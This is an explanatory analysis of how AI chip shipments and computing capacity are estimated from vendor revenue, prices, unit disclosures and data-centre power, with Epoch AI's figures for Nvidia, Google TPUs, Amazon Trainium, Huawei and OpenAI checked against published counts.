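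Some of the prices are rough estimates. Outside estimates for the TPU v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000, or $3,500 to $5,700 per H100e. But even the lowest B300 price in Epoch AI's range is $15,000 per H100e, so the gap between Nvidia's chips and the in-house ones is far larger than the uncertainty in these estimates.

### What the in-house prices leave out

Most of that gap is profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 75 per cent in the quarter to July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e. A TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, or $2,000 to $2,400 per H100e, so the two chips have similar production costs for the same computing power. Google pays more than the production cost because Broadcom keeps a margin of around 60 per cent. Amazon pays its outside partners much less, so its $4,000 for a Trainium2,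 or $6,100 per H100e, is nearer to a production cost. On that basis, Trainium2 is the most expensive of the three per H100e.

The price Google or Amazon pays for a TPU or Trainium chip also excludes the salaries of its own engineers who design the chips and write software for them, which appear elsewhere in its accounts. Nvidia has to cover the same kind of expense through its prices. Its research and development cost $7.1 billion in the quarter to July, about 7 per cent of revenue. Neither Google nor Amazon publishes a comparable figure for its chips. If, for example, Google spent $2 billion on designing the TPU v7 and bought a million of them, the cost per chip would rise from $12,000 to $14,000, and the cost per H100e from $5,200 to $6,100, still well below Nvidia's price.

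The prices also cover different equipment. Epoch AI's TPU price covers only the chip module. Its B200 and B300 prices are based partly on the prices of whole racks. Epoch AI reduces them to allow for networking, but they still include some CPUs and other server parts. None of the prices includes the building or its power supply.

Epoch AI values TPUs, Google's in-house chips, at what Google pays Broadcom. It plans to switch to the average price that all customers pay as Google begins to sell TPUs to companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Any profit Google makes on those sales will then raise the recorded spending on TPUs, even if the hardware and the number of chips stay the same.

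### Price changes and the cost of memory

The price of a single type of chip also changes over time. Epoch AI's average price for the H100, which includes its successor the H200, fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Revenue from these chips could therefore have fallen by 17 per cent even if the number sold had stayed the same.

Memory raised costs in 2026. In August, Nvidia described memory prices as extreme and expected them to rise further in 2027. It has so far honoured the agreed prices on existing orders and absorbed the difference. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next. If Nvidia's selling prices stay the same, a fall to 71.5 per cent means that the cost of its goods rises by 13 per cent, from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. Some of this increase may come from the switch to Rubin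 rather than from memory.

New prices take effect in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. Nvidia has not disclosed the size of the increases or the products they cover, but its margin forecast of 72 to 73 per cent allows a rough estimate. If costs stopped rising, an average price increase of about 4 per cent would lift the margin from 71.5 to 72.5 per cent. If costs rose by another 10 per cent, prices would have to rise by 14 per cent. At constant prices, the forecast revenue growth of 75 per cent would be 69 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second.

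The effect of memory costs on chip prices depends on the vendor's margin. If the price of memory rises from $15 to $22.50 a gigabyte, a chip with 288 gigabytes, such as the B300, costs $2,160 more to make. A vendor that passes on only this amount raises a price of $43,000 by 5 per cent. To keep a 75 per cent margin, the vendor must charge four times the extra cost, which raises the price by 20 per cent. Nvidia's expected margins suggest that its price increase will fall between the two.

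Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has also risen, from about $18 billion with the H100's generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin, partly because Nvidia now supplies more of a data centre's equipment, including CPUs and networking. A customer that equips one gigawatt with Rubin pays Nvidia 60 per cent more than it would for Blackwell, but some of the extra money buys equipment that other companies used to sell.

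### One chip in four sets of figures

Reports on the AI boom give vendors' revenue, cloud companies' capital expenditure and rental income, and AI developers' spending on computing power. These payments overlap, so adding the figures counts the same money several times.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sells a B300 for $43,000. Suppose a cloud company buys one at that price, spends another $37,000 per chip on servers, networking, the building and its power supply, and then rents the chip to an AI developer for $4 an hour all year.

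| Figure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $43,000 | $0 |
| Cloud company's capital expenditure | $80,000 | $0 |
| Cloud company's rental income | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| AI developer's spending on computing power | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Sum | $193,000 | $70,000 |

The sum for the first year is more than four times the price of the chip. Nvidia's $43,000 is part of the cloud company's $80,000. The rental income and the developer's spending are a single payment, which the cloud company records as income and the developer as an expense. The rent also pays back the $80,000 over several years, so adding it to capital expenditure counts the investment again. In the second year the sum is $70,000, although nobody has bought a new chip. (Cloud companies also spread the cost of the chip over its expected life as depreciation, which gives a fifth number for the same purchase.)

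When more companies sell or rent out the same chip, it adds more entries to company accounts. Some of Nvidia's sales go to "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia reports that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, also rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. If a hyperscaler rents a chip from a neocloud and rents it to a developer, both companies record rental income from it.

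A chip used in-house produces fewer accounting entries than one rented to customers. When Google buys a TPU for its own models, Broadcom records revenue and Google records capital expenditure, but nobody pays to rent the chip, so a count based on rental income would miss it.

Nvidia's revenue is becoming a mix of chip sales and rent. The company guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income from part of a data centre and takes a share of the rent above that minimum. These agreements came to $32 billion by November 2026. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that under this arrangement "we get paid twice". According to Jon Peddie Research, she described the two payments as revenue from the initial sale and a share of what the AI clouds earn from their customers. Only the sale revenue corresponds to new chips, so an analyst will have to subtract the share of rent before dividing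 revenue by a price per chip. Nvidia's own cloud service creates a similar overlap, because it mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back.

Money that a chip vendor invests in AI developers can also return to it as revenue. By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, which need the money largely for computing power. Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia replies that the developers have strong demand from customers, and that it could redeploy the equipment if one of them failed. Whoever is right about the risk, the chips bought with this money exist and belong in the count. But adding the $50 billion to Nvidia's revenue would double-count any part that the developers spend on Nvidia's chips.

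Capital expenditure is also much larger than spending on accelerators. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, an average of about $200 billion a quarter. Its own hyperscale revenue in the quarter to October was $60.1 billion, about 30 per cent of that average. The two amounts don't cover exactly the same companies, and the hyperscalers also buy in-house chips. But much of the remaining 70 per cent goes on buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. If a company builds data centres earlier than planned, its capital expenditure can jump a year or more before it installs any extra chips.

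### The strengths of revenue figures

Revenue has clear advantages over other evidence on AI computing power. Outside auditors check Nvidia's annual accounts, though not its quarterly ones. Nvidia reports revenue every three months, and published its results for the quarter to July 2026 after 31 days and those for the quarter to October after 23. The reported figures are also far more precise than estimates calculated from them. Nvidia reports revenue to the nearest million dollars, whereas most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

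## Chip counts and the estimates built on them

Chip companies report revenue every quarter but rarely disclose how many chips they sold. The few published counts are valuable because analysts can test their estimates against them. These counts need careful reading because companies do not all define "chip" or "shipped" the same way.

### Counts that companies have published

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide that put shipments to date at 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Epoch AI points out that the slide's small print counts each Blackwell chip as two GPUs. Each B200 or B300 contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, in one package. Customers buy packages and analysts normally count them, so the 6 million Blackwell GPUs are 3 million chips by the usual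 count.

At 2.53 H100e each, those 3 million chips amount to 7.6 million H100e. An analyst who mistook the 6 million for packages would get 15.2 million. The extra 7.6 million would equal more than a third of the world total at the end of 2025.

A Blackwell rack has 72 packages, which contain 144 dies and make up 36 "superchips", each with two packages and a CPU. A headline about 10,000 Blackwell units could therefore mean 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 packages, depending on whether the writer counted dies, packages or superchips.

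Leaving out chips made for China lowers the chip count proportionally more than it lowers total computing power. The table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists about 1.6 million Hopper chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Including them would raise the Hopper count by 40 per cent, but most were H20s, which are less powerful than H100s, so together they add only about 340,000 H100e.

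Amazon reported on 5 February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. Epoch AI uses this figure, equal to about 0.94 million H100e, as its estimate of deliveries up to the end of 2025, and suggests an error of perhaps 10 per cent. The figure probably includes chips that arrived in January. It may also leave out chips still waiting for installation, because Amazon described the 1.4 million as fully subscribed, which suggests they were running.

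Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that competes with Huawei, publishes exact unit counts. It made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. The other 10,237 went into inventory, so counting production instead of sales would give a total 9 per cent higher.

Both numbers cover all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes the small chips as follows.

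1. Growth rates in the annual report imply that Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943.
2. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 were all Siyuan 590s, the company's main accelerator, and that the other 13,901 were small chips.
3. Small chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each.
4. They earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 accelerators, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

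The second step is questionable because it subtracts production from sales, and the 25,042 may include some small chips. But other estimates of Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 also come to 25,000 or 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or 80 per cent, which is close to the 79 per cent of revenue that Cambricon earned from its largest customer. Even with twice as many small chips, the 2025 estimate would fall by less than 7 per cent.

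Because Cambricon publishes both units and revenue, analysts can calculate its average price instead of assuming one. The price of a Siyuan 590 rose by 26 per cent, from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 to 58,800 in 2025, perhaps because ByteDance had received a discount as the first large buyer. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have given about 139,000 chips, 26 per cent too many.

Sales targets are much weaker evidence than counts. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aims for 500,000 units in 2026. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory mid-year. It appears not to have published a sales figure since.

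### The range of estimates for Huawei

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes or a revenue figure from which to calculate the number. Epoch AI therefore combines outside estimates, which for 2025 come from the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the broker Bernstein and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The last column of the table converts these estimates at about 0.35 H100e per chip for the older Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the newer 910C, the ratios implied by Epoch AI's totals.

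| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | at most 150,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 230,000 (910C only) |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest, a gap that may partly reflect different definitions. Huawei long relied on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips produced entirely within China. If so, the low figure leaves out chips that Huawei can deliver to customers using foreign parts, which the higher estimates include.

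Bernstein and SemiAnalysis estimate similar totals but disagree about the type of chip. SemiAnalysis's estimate has 15 per cent more chips than Bernstein's but over 40 per cent more computing power, because most of its chips are 910Cs. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because the firm explains it in far more detail, whereas the other figures reached the public through brief press reports. That preference is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about the analysts rather than new evidence about the chips. SemiAnalysis's figures were also a projection.

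Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for Huawei in 2025. Bernstein's numbers and the Commerce Department's number fall outside it. Epoch AI warns against taking the intervals for Huawei's unit counts too literally. The disagreement among the analysts is a better guide to the uncertainty.

### Units and computing power

Google's TPUs show how far chip counts and computing power can diverge. The table's figures for the two quarters of 2026 come from Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Those for the third quarter of 2025 come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, which Epoch AI may have revised since.

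| TPU shipments | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 781,000 | about 485,000 | about 800,000 |
| Computing power (H100e) | 0.8 million | about 1 million | 2 million |
| H100e per chip | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Broadcom shipped about as many TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but the 2026 shipments had two and a half times the computing power. In 2025 nearly all of the TPUs were v6e chips, a cheaper model rated at 0.93 H100e. Those shipped in the 2026 quarter averaged 2.5 H100e each, more than the v7's 2.3, which suggests that some were a newer model. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the next model, the TPU v8i.

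Broadcom's revenue did not track either measure. *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*, an article from the Japanese business publisher Toyo Keizai, reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for May to July 2026, up 54 per cent from the previous quarter. It also reports that shipments of custom accelerators, the category that includes TPUs, grew more than 3.5-fold in a year. "Shipments" here probably means dollars. Revenue from custom accelerators rose 3.6-fold, from about $3.4 billion a year earlier to about $12.2 billion, or 73 per cent of AI chip revenue, while the number of TPUs per quarter barely changed.

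Large errors in the number of old, weak chips have little effect on estimates of total computing power. Estimates of how many first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Each has roughly 0.19 H100e, so together they provide 38,000 to 190,000 H100e, compared with 940,000 for Trainium2. Meta has disclosed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI leaves them out, along with chips from Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, and believes these omissions make up less than a tenth of the world total.

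Epoch AI considers the H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a model for users often depends more on memory and on the connections between chips. For this use, Epoch AI has devised an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long text already in memory. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300, the B300 in its usual server, scores eight times as high as an H200 on this index. Measured in H100e, it rates only about 2.5 times as high. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 73 per cent of all capacity sold when measured by the index, but 50 per cent when measured by peak arithmetic. Like peak arithmetic, the index is a theoretical rating, and in a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, a GB300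 reached about half the calculated throughput.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia has published its cumulative count only once in this form, so Epoch AI calculates quarterly sales from revenue. The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed its revenue from Blackwell, which was in its first quarter on the market. The figures below are rounded, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

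1. **Isolate compute revenue.** Nvidia's compute revenue for the quarter was about $33 billion. Taking off 3 per cent for software and cloud services leaves $32 billion.
2. **Divide it among chip types.** Nvidia put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion, a third of the total. The H20 had a share of about 13 per cent while Nvidia could sell it to China. The remaining 54 per cent goes to the H100 and H200, which Epoch AI treats as one chip.
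3. **Divide by the average selling price.** This gives the number of chips.
4. **Multiply by H100e per chip.** This gives their computing power.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $10.7 billion | $37,200 | 287,000 | 725,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $17.2 billion | $28,200 | 609,000 | 609,000 |
| H20 | $4.2 billion | $12,200 | 341,000 | 51,000 |
| Total | $32.0 billion | – | 1,237,000 | 1,385,000 |

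The B200 accounted for less than a quarter of the chips, a third of the revenue and more than half of the computing power.

5. **Simulate the uncertainty.** Instead of one price for the B200, Epoch AI's program draws prices at random from a range of about $33,000 to $42,000. It also varies the revenue shares and the deduction for software, and repeats the calculation many times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and 90 per cent of the results fall within the published interval. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation.
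6. **Interpolate to calendar quarters.** The fiscal quarter began on 28 October 2024, so 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate, which assigns 65/91 of the B200s, or 205,000, to the last calendar quarter of 2024 and the rest to the next.

Epoch AI's own estimate is 201,000 B200s for the last quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 172,000 to 235,000. The close agreement confirms that these steps reproduce its method, but not that the result is correct.

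The price is the least certain input. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of 72 B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Networking made up 18 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the time, and subtracting that share leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. The bank HSBC gives a lower price of $2.6 million per rack, or $36,000 per chip before any deduction. Epoch AI chose its wider range to allow for such disagreements and calls the widening "somewhat unprincipled".

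Mistakes in dividing revenue between chip types partly cancel out in the total chip count. If $1 billion assigned to the H100 and H200 came from B200s, the estimate includes 35,000 too many of the older chips and 27,000 too few of the newer ones. The total is only about 8,000 chips too high, but the estimated computing power is 32,000 H100e too low.

The last step assumes a constant rate of sales, which is a poor assumption for a new chip. If sales of the B200 had risen in a straight line from zero, only 51 per cent of the quarter's chips, or 146,000, would have been sold by 31 December. That is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the calendar quarter. Interpolation only moves chips between neighbouring quarters, so the cumulative total stays the same.

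AMD reports one data-centre revenue figure that includes its ordinary processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much came from accelerators. It relies mainly on two disclosures, that accelerator revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It estimates $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Chip prices are also uncertain. AMD's MI325X may have sold for $10,000 to $20,000, so $100 million of revenue could represent 5,000 to 10,000 chips.

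The timing of AMD's sales is also hard to establish. According to Epoch AI's notes, AMD delivered most of the 44,500 MI300A chips for the El Capitan supercomputer in the middle of 2024, and sales of the chip then declined. But in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the chip's sales were highest in the last quarter of 2024, at about 52,000.

### From Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

Google does not publish the price it pays for a TPU. Epoch AI can collect reported prices for Nvidia's chips, but it has to estimate TPU prices mostly from production costs.

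The estimate of Google's TPU spending starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Custom accelerators made up about 65 per cent of this, or $13 billion, and the rest came from networking. Analysts put Google's share of the accelerators at around 90 per cent, which gives TPU spending of about $12 billion. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the spending of Meta, the other main customer. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it had spent $987 million with Broadcom. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

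The production cost of a TPU is the sum of four parts: the die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board and power parts with final assembly and testing. Broadcom then adds its margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50 per cent, $12,500 at 60 per cent and $14,300 at 65 per cent, margins that span Epoch AI's range. Moving from the lowest margin to the highest reduces the number of chips estimated from a given revenue by 30 per cent.

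The choice of TPU model matters even more. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought at Epoch AI's approximate prices if Google had spent it all on one type of TPU.

| TPU | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

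Replacing v5es with v6es triples the computing power even though the number of chips falls by a third. Replacing v6es with v7s cuts the number of chips by two-thirds but computing power by only 14 per cent. An analyst therefore needs to know when production switched from one model to the next. Google and Broadcom disclose little about the timing, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts.

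In January 2026, experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google switches TPU models faster than it had assumed. Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the production mix and Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 per cent. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 per cent and that of their total cost by 3 per cent, so a check against total spending would hardly have detected the original error.

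The method also needs to change as Broadcom gains customers. Toyo Keizai reports that Anthropic has overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer and that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom accelerator. An estimate based only on Google's share of the revenue would now miss the TPUs that Anthropic buys directly. If both figures cover the same quarter, dividing all $12.2 billion of accelerator revenue by 800,000 TPUs gives an upper limit of about $15,200 for the average TPU price, because some of the revenue came from other chips.

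The limit is compatible with an estimate by the bank UBS. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* reports that UBS expected TPUs to sell for $10,500 to $15,000 each in 2026. UBS also forecast shipments of 3.7 million that year. Epoch AI's estimates for the second and third quarters total about 1.3 million, so the other two quarters would have to supply about 2.4 million.

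### How the estimates compare with published counts

Nvidia's and Amazon's disclosures provide a check on some of these calculations. Nvidia's figures cover sales outside China up to October 2025. In the row for Nvidia's computing power, both the company's disclosed chip counts and Epoch AI's estimates are converted at 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
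|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Computing power of both (H100e) | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |
| Hopper revenue | $126 billion | $100 billion | +26% |
| Trainium2 chips, first estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

Epoch AI reasonably used Nvidia's disclosure of Hopper shipments to improve its estimate, so the agreement between the two is not an independent test of the method. Epoch AI had found a bug in its program that made Nvidia's prices higher than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to its old value.

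Blackwell shipments provide a better test, and here the estimate is too low. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, not 6 million. The published 90 per cent intervals do not cover the gap either, because Epoch AI's table would add up to only 2.97 million chips even if Blackwell sales were at the top of the interval in every quarter. The intervals were therefore too narrow, or one of the assumptions behind them was wrong.

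One possible explanation is that the assumed prices are too high. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be 15 per cent lower. That would put the B200 at about $31,500, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia also sells some Blackwell chips outside its racks and some weaker B100s, both of which cost less.

A mistake in dividing revenue between the two generations could explain both Nvidia discrepancies. Huang said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI assigns them $126 billion. Moving about $18 billion of that to Blackwell would account for the missing 460,000 chips and leave Hopper with $108 billion, or $27,000 per chip. Epoch AI considers a large mistake unlikely, because Nvidia has been fairly specific about how much revenue each generation brought in. The gap in Hopper revenue could also exist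 because Huang rounded his figure heavily or because the $126 billion includes server parts. Epoch AI counts sales of the L40, a cheaper chip, as zero, but they are probably too small to explain the gap. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

The first Trainium2 estimate did not use revenue, so it failed for different reasons. You et al. started with two Amazon data-centre sites in Indiana and Mississippi, part of Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic. They estimated that the sites held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumed that this was about half of the total, which gave 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon published its figure of 1.4 million a month later.

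Two errors, multiplied together, account for the whole difference. Epoch AI now estimates that the sites had about 1.03 million chips online at the end of 2025, so the first figure was 26 per cent too high. Those chips made up about 74 per cent of Amazon's total, and assuming 52 per cent inflated the result by another 42 per cent. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, a large change for Amazon but less than 4 per cent of the world total.

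Epoch AI later rebuilt the calculation with wider assumptions and got 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's number is near the bottom of that interval. Observations of the sites established a useful minimum of about a million chips, but they could not show how many Amazon had elsewhere.

### Evidence independent of revenue

A shipment estimate derived from revenue cannot confirm a trend in revenue. If an analyst divides revenue by a fixed price, the estimated number of chips grows at exactly the same rate as revenue, whatever happened to actual shipments.

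If Nvidia raises prices by 14 per cent in fiscal 2028 and ships the same number of chips, its revenue will rise by 14 per cent. An analyst who estimates shipments by dividing revenue by the old prices will count 14 per cent more chips, and may then cite that increase as proof that higher sales volumes drove the revenue growth.

The same circular reasoning can be harder to notice when the data include estimated spending. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's table gives $7.4 billion of spending on B200s, which is 201,000 chips times $37,000. But the chip count came from dividing Nvidia's revenue by a similar price, so the multiplication just restores part of the original $11 billion. For TPUs, one of Epoch AI's ways of estimating 2025 spending was to scale up the 2024 figure by about 75 per cent, the same percentage by which Google's capital expenditure rose that year. That estimate can't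 be used to test whether TPU spending keeps pace with capital expenditure.

Revenue-based estimates contain more information than revenue alone because they include evidence about which chips customers bought and what those chips can do. The estimates are only as good as that evidence, and an assumed product mix or price cannot be treated as a finding.

Published unit counts are the best independent check, as long as the analyst has not already used them to adjust the prices. Customs records can also help. Epoch AI introduced an explorer of AI chip imports based on these records in October 2026, according to its *AI chips* page.

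Morgan Stanley forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on the packaging capacity reserved for them. In January 2026, You and colleagues thought this was too low because it did not fit their own estimate of 2.5 million. But the forecast fits well with what Amazon later disclosed, since adding the roughly 300,000 chips from 2024 gives about 1.4 million. Some of the chips that TSMC packaged late in 2025 would have reached Amazon only in 2026, however.

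Epoch AI also estimates the share of the world's advanced chip production, memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Analysts can use such figures to check the chip counts if the figures come from suppliers' output. But if an analyst calculates the memory total by multiplying estimated chip sales by the memory in each chip, any error in the sales estimate carries over into the memory total.

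Export rules sometimes help analysts estimate chip counts. A rule of January 2026 limited Nvidia's exports of H200s to China to half of its cumulative American sales of the chip. Bloomberg reported that these exports could reach 1 million, from which Epoch AI inferred a total of about 2 million H200s. Reuters reported about 700,000 in inventory at the start of 2026, which would leave 1.3 million already shipped. This subtraction works only if the 2 million include unsold chips, even though the export limit is based on sales. Still, 1.3 million would be about 60 per cent of the Hopper chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold outside China from July 2024 onwards. That share is consistent with a separate forecast that most Hopper sales from that point would be H200s.

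## From chips sold to chips in service

Most published counts and revenue models track chips only until delivery. Epoch AI's cumulative total therefore includes chips that are not yet in service and chips that are no longer in service.

Users of the data can easily overlook the difference between chips sold and chips in service. The data vendor GDELT Cloud, for example, supplies Epoch AI's sales estimates as "cumulative installed compute".

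### The running total at the end of 2025

Vendors had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips entered service one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they took two quarters. These estimates equal the sales totals for the end of September and the end of June.

Sales came to about 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters. Each month of lag between sale and service therefore removes about 1.3 million H100e from the running total, equal to three-quarters of the computing power OpenAI was using at the time.

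Epoch AI uses a lag of one quarter as its reference case but doesn't claim to know the true lag. Its model of OpenAI's chips varies the lag from half a quarter to two quarters. A lag of half a quarter would put the running total at about 18 million H100e, so a fair range for the end of 2025 is 12 to 18 million.

### How long installation takes

CoreWeave has given the clearest evidence on the lag between receiving hardware and earning money from it. It put the lag at about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late 2025. Nvidia's more recent figure for Rubin, about a month for its hyperscale customers, also suggests that the lag has shortened.

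These figures leave out part of the lag between sale and first use, which makes it look well under one quarter. CoreWeave measures from when the hardware arrives, but Nvidia may have recorded the sale earlier, when it shipped the chips to a server manufacturer. If the manufacturer takes six weeks to build, test and ship the servers, and CoreWeave needs four more to install them, the lag is ten weeks, or most of a quarter. One quarter therefore remains a reasonable assumption even though installation has become faster.

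Some chips sit unused for much longer because their owner has nowhere to plug them in. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that power was a bigger problem for the company than the supply of chips. He said Microsoft had chips in inventory that it couldn't use because it lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with electricity. He didn't say how many chips this affected.

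Even a small share of long-delayed chips can noticeably reduce the total in service. Suppose that nine-tenths of all chips start work one quarter after their sale and the other tenth wait a full year. At threefold annual growth, 14.3 million of the 20 million H100e would be running, almost a million fewer than the 15.2 million if every chip started after one quarter. An estimate based on installation times at well-run sites would miss this shortfall.

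### Chip power and site power

Analysts can avoid some of this guesswork by starting from data centres in operation. They usually estimate the number of chips from a data centre's electrical capacity, but they need to allow for the chips using well under half of its electricity.

Epoch AI calculates the power needed by a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which combine B200 accelerators with CPUs, in three steps. A server needs 1.53 times as much power as its accelerators, because it also contains CPUs and other parts. Switches and management computers add another 14 per cent, which gives the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by about 1.4, so the whole site needs 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 times the power of its accelerators.

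For the older H100, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a server multiplier of 1.82 instead of 1.53. The table applies these multipliers to one chip of each type.

| Power per chip | H100 | B200 in a GB200 system |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With all IT equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| With the whole site | 2,034 W | 2,926 W |
| H100e per megawatt of IT power | 688 | 1,211 |
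| H100e per megawatt of site power | 492 | 865 |

A site with one gigawatt of total capacity can power about 342,000 B200s, at 2,926 watts per chip. Dividing the site's capacity by the B200's own 1,200 watts gives about 833,000, which is too high.

For the last multiplier, Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for sites owned by companies such as Google and Amazon, whose cooling is more efficient, and 1.4 for others. With a multiplier of 1.2, a GB200 site needs 2.1 times the power of its chips.

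Data centres also consume less electricity than their capacity allows. According to Epoch AI, they draw on average 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An estimate of the stock of chips that treats electricity use as capacity would therefore be 20 to 40 per cent too low.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into about 1.7 million H100e, Epoch AI had to estimate which chips OpenAI was using.

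OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so chips from earlier years stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the lag. On this assumption, OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. The simplified calculation below uses this ratio and treats 1.9 gigawatts as IT power.

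1. One Blackwell chip and 1.48 Hopper chips together need 2,090 + 1.48 × 1,453 ≈ 4,240 watts.
2. Dividing 1.9 gigawatts by 4,240 watts gives 448,000 such groups, or 448,000 Blackwell chips and 663,000 Hopper chips.
3. The Blackwell chips count as 448,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.13 million H100e and the Hopper chips as 0.66 million, which makes 1.8 million in all.

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate is slightly lower partly because the model includes some A100s, chips from the generation before Hopper that provide far less computing power per watt.

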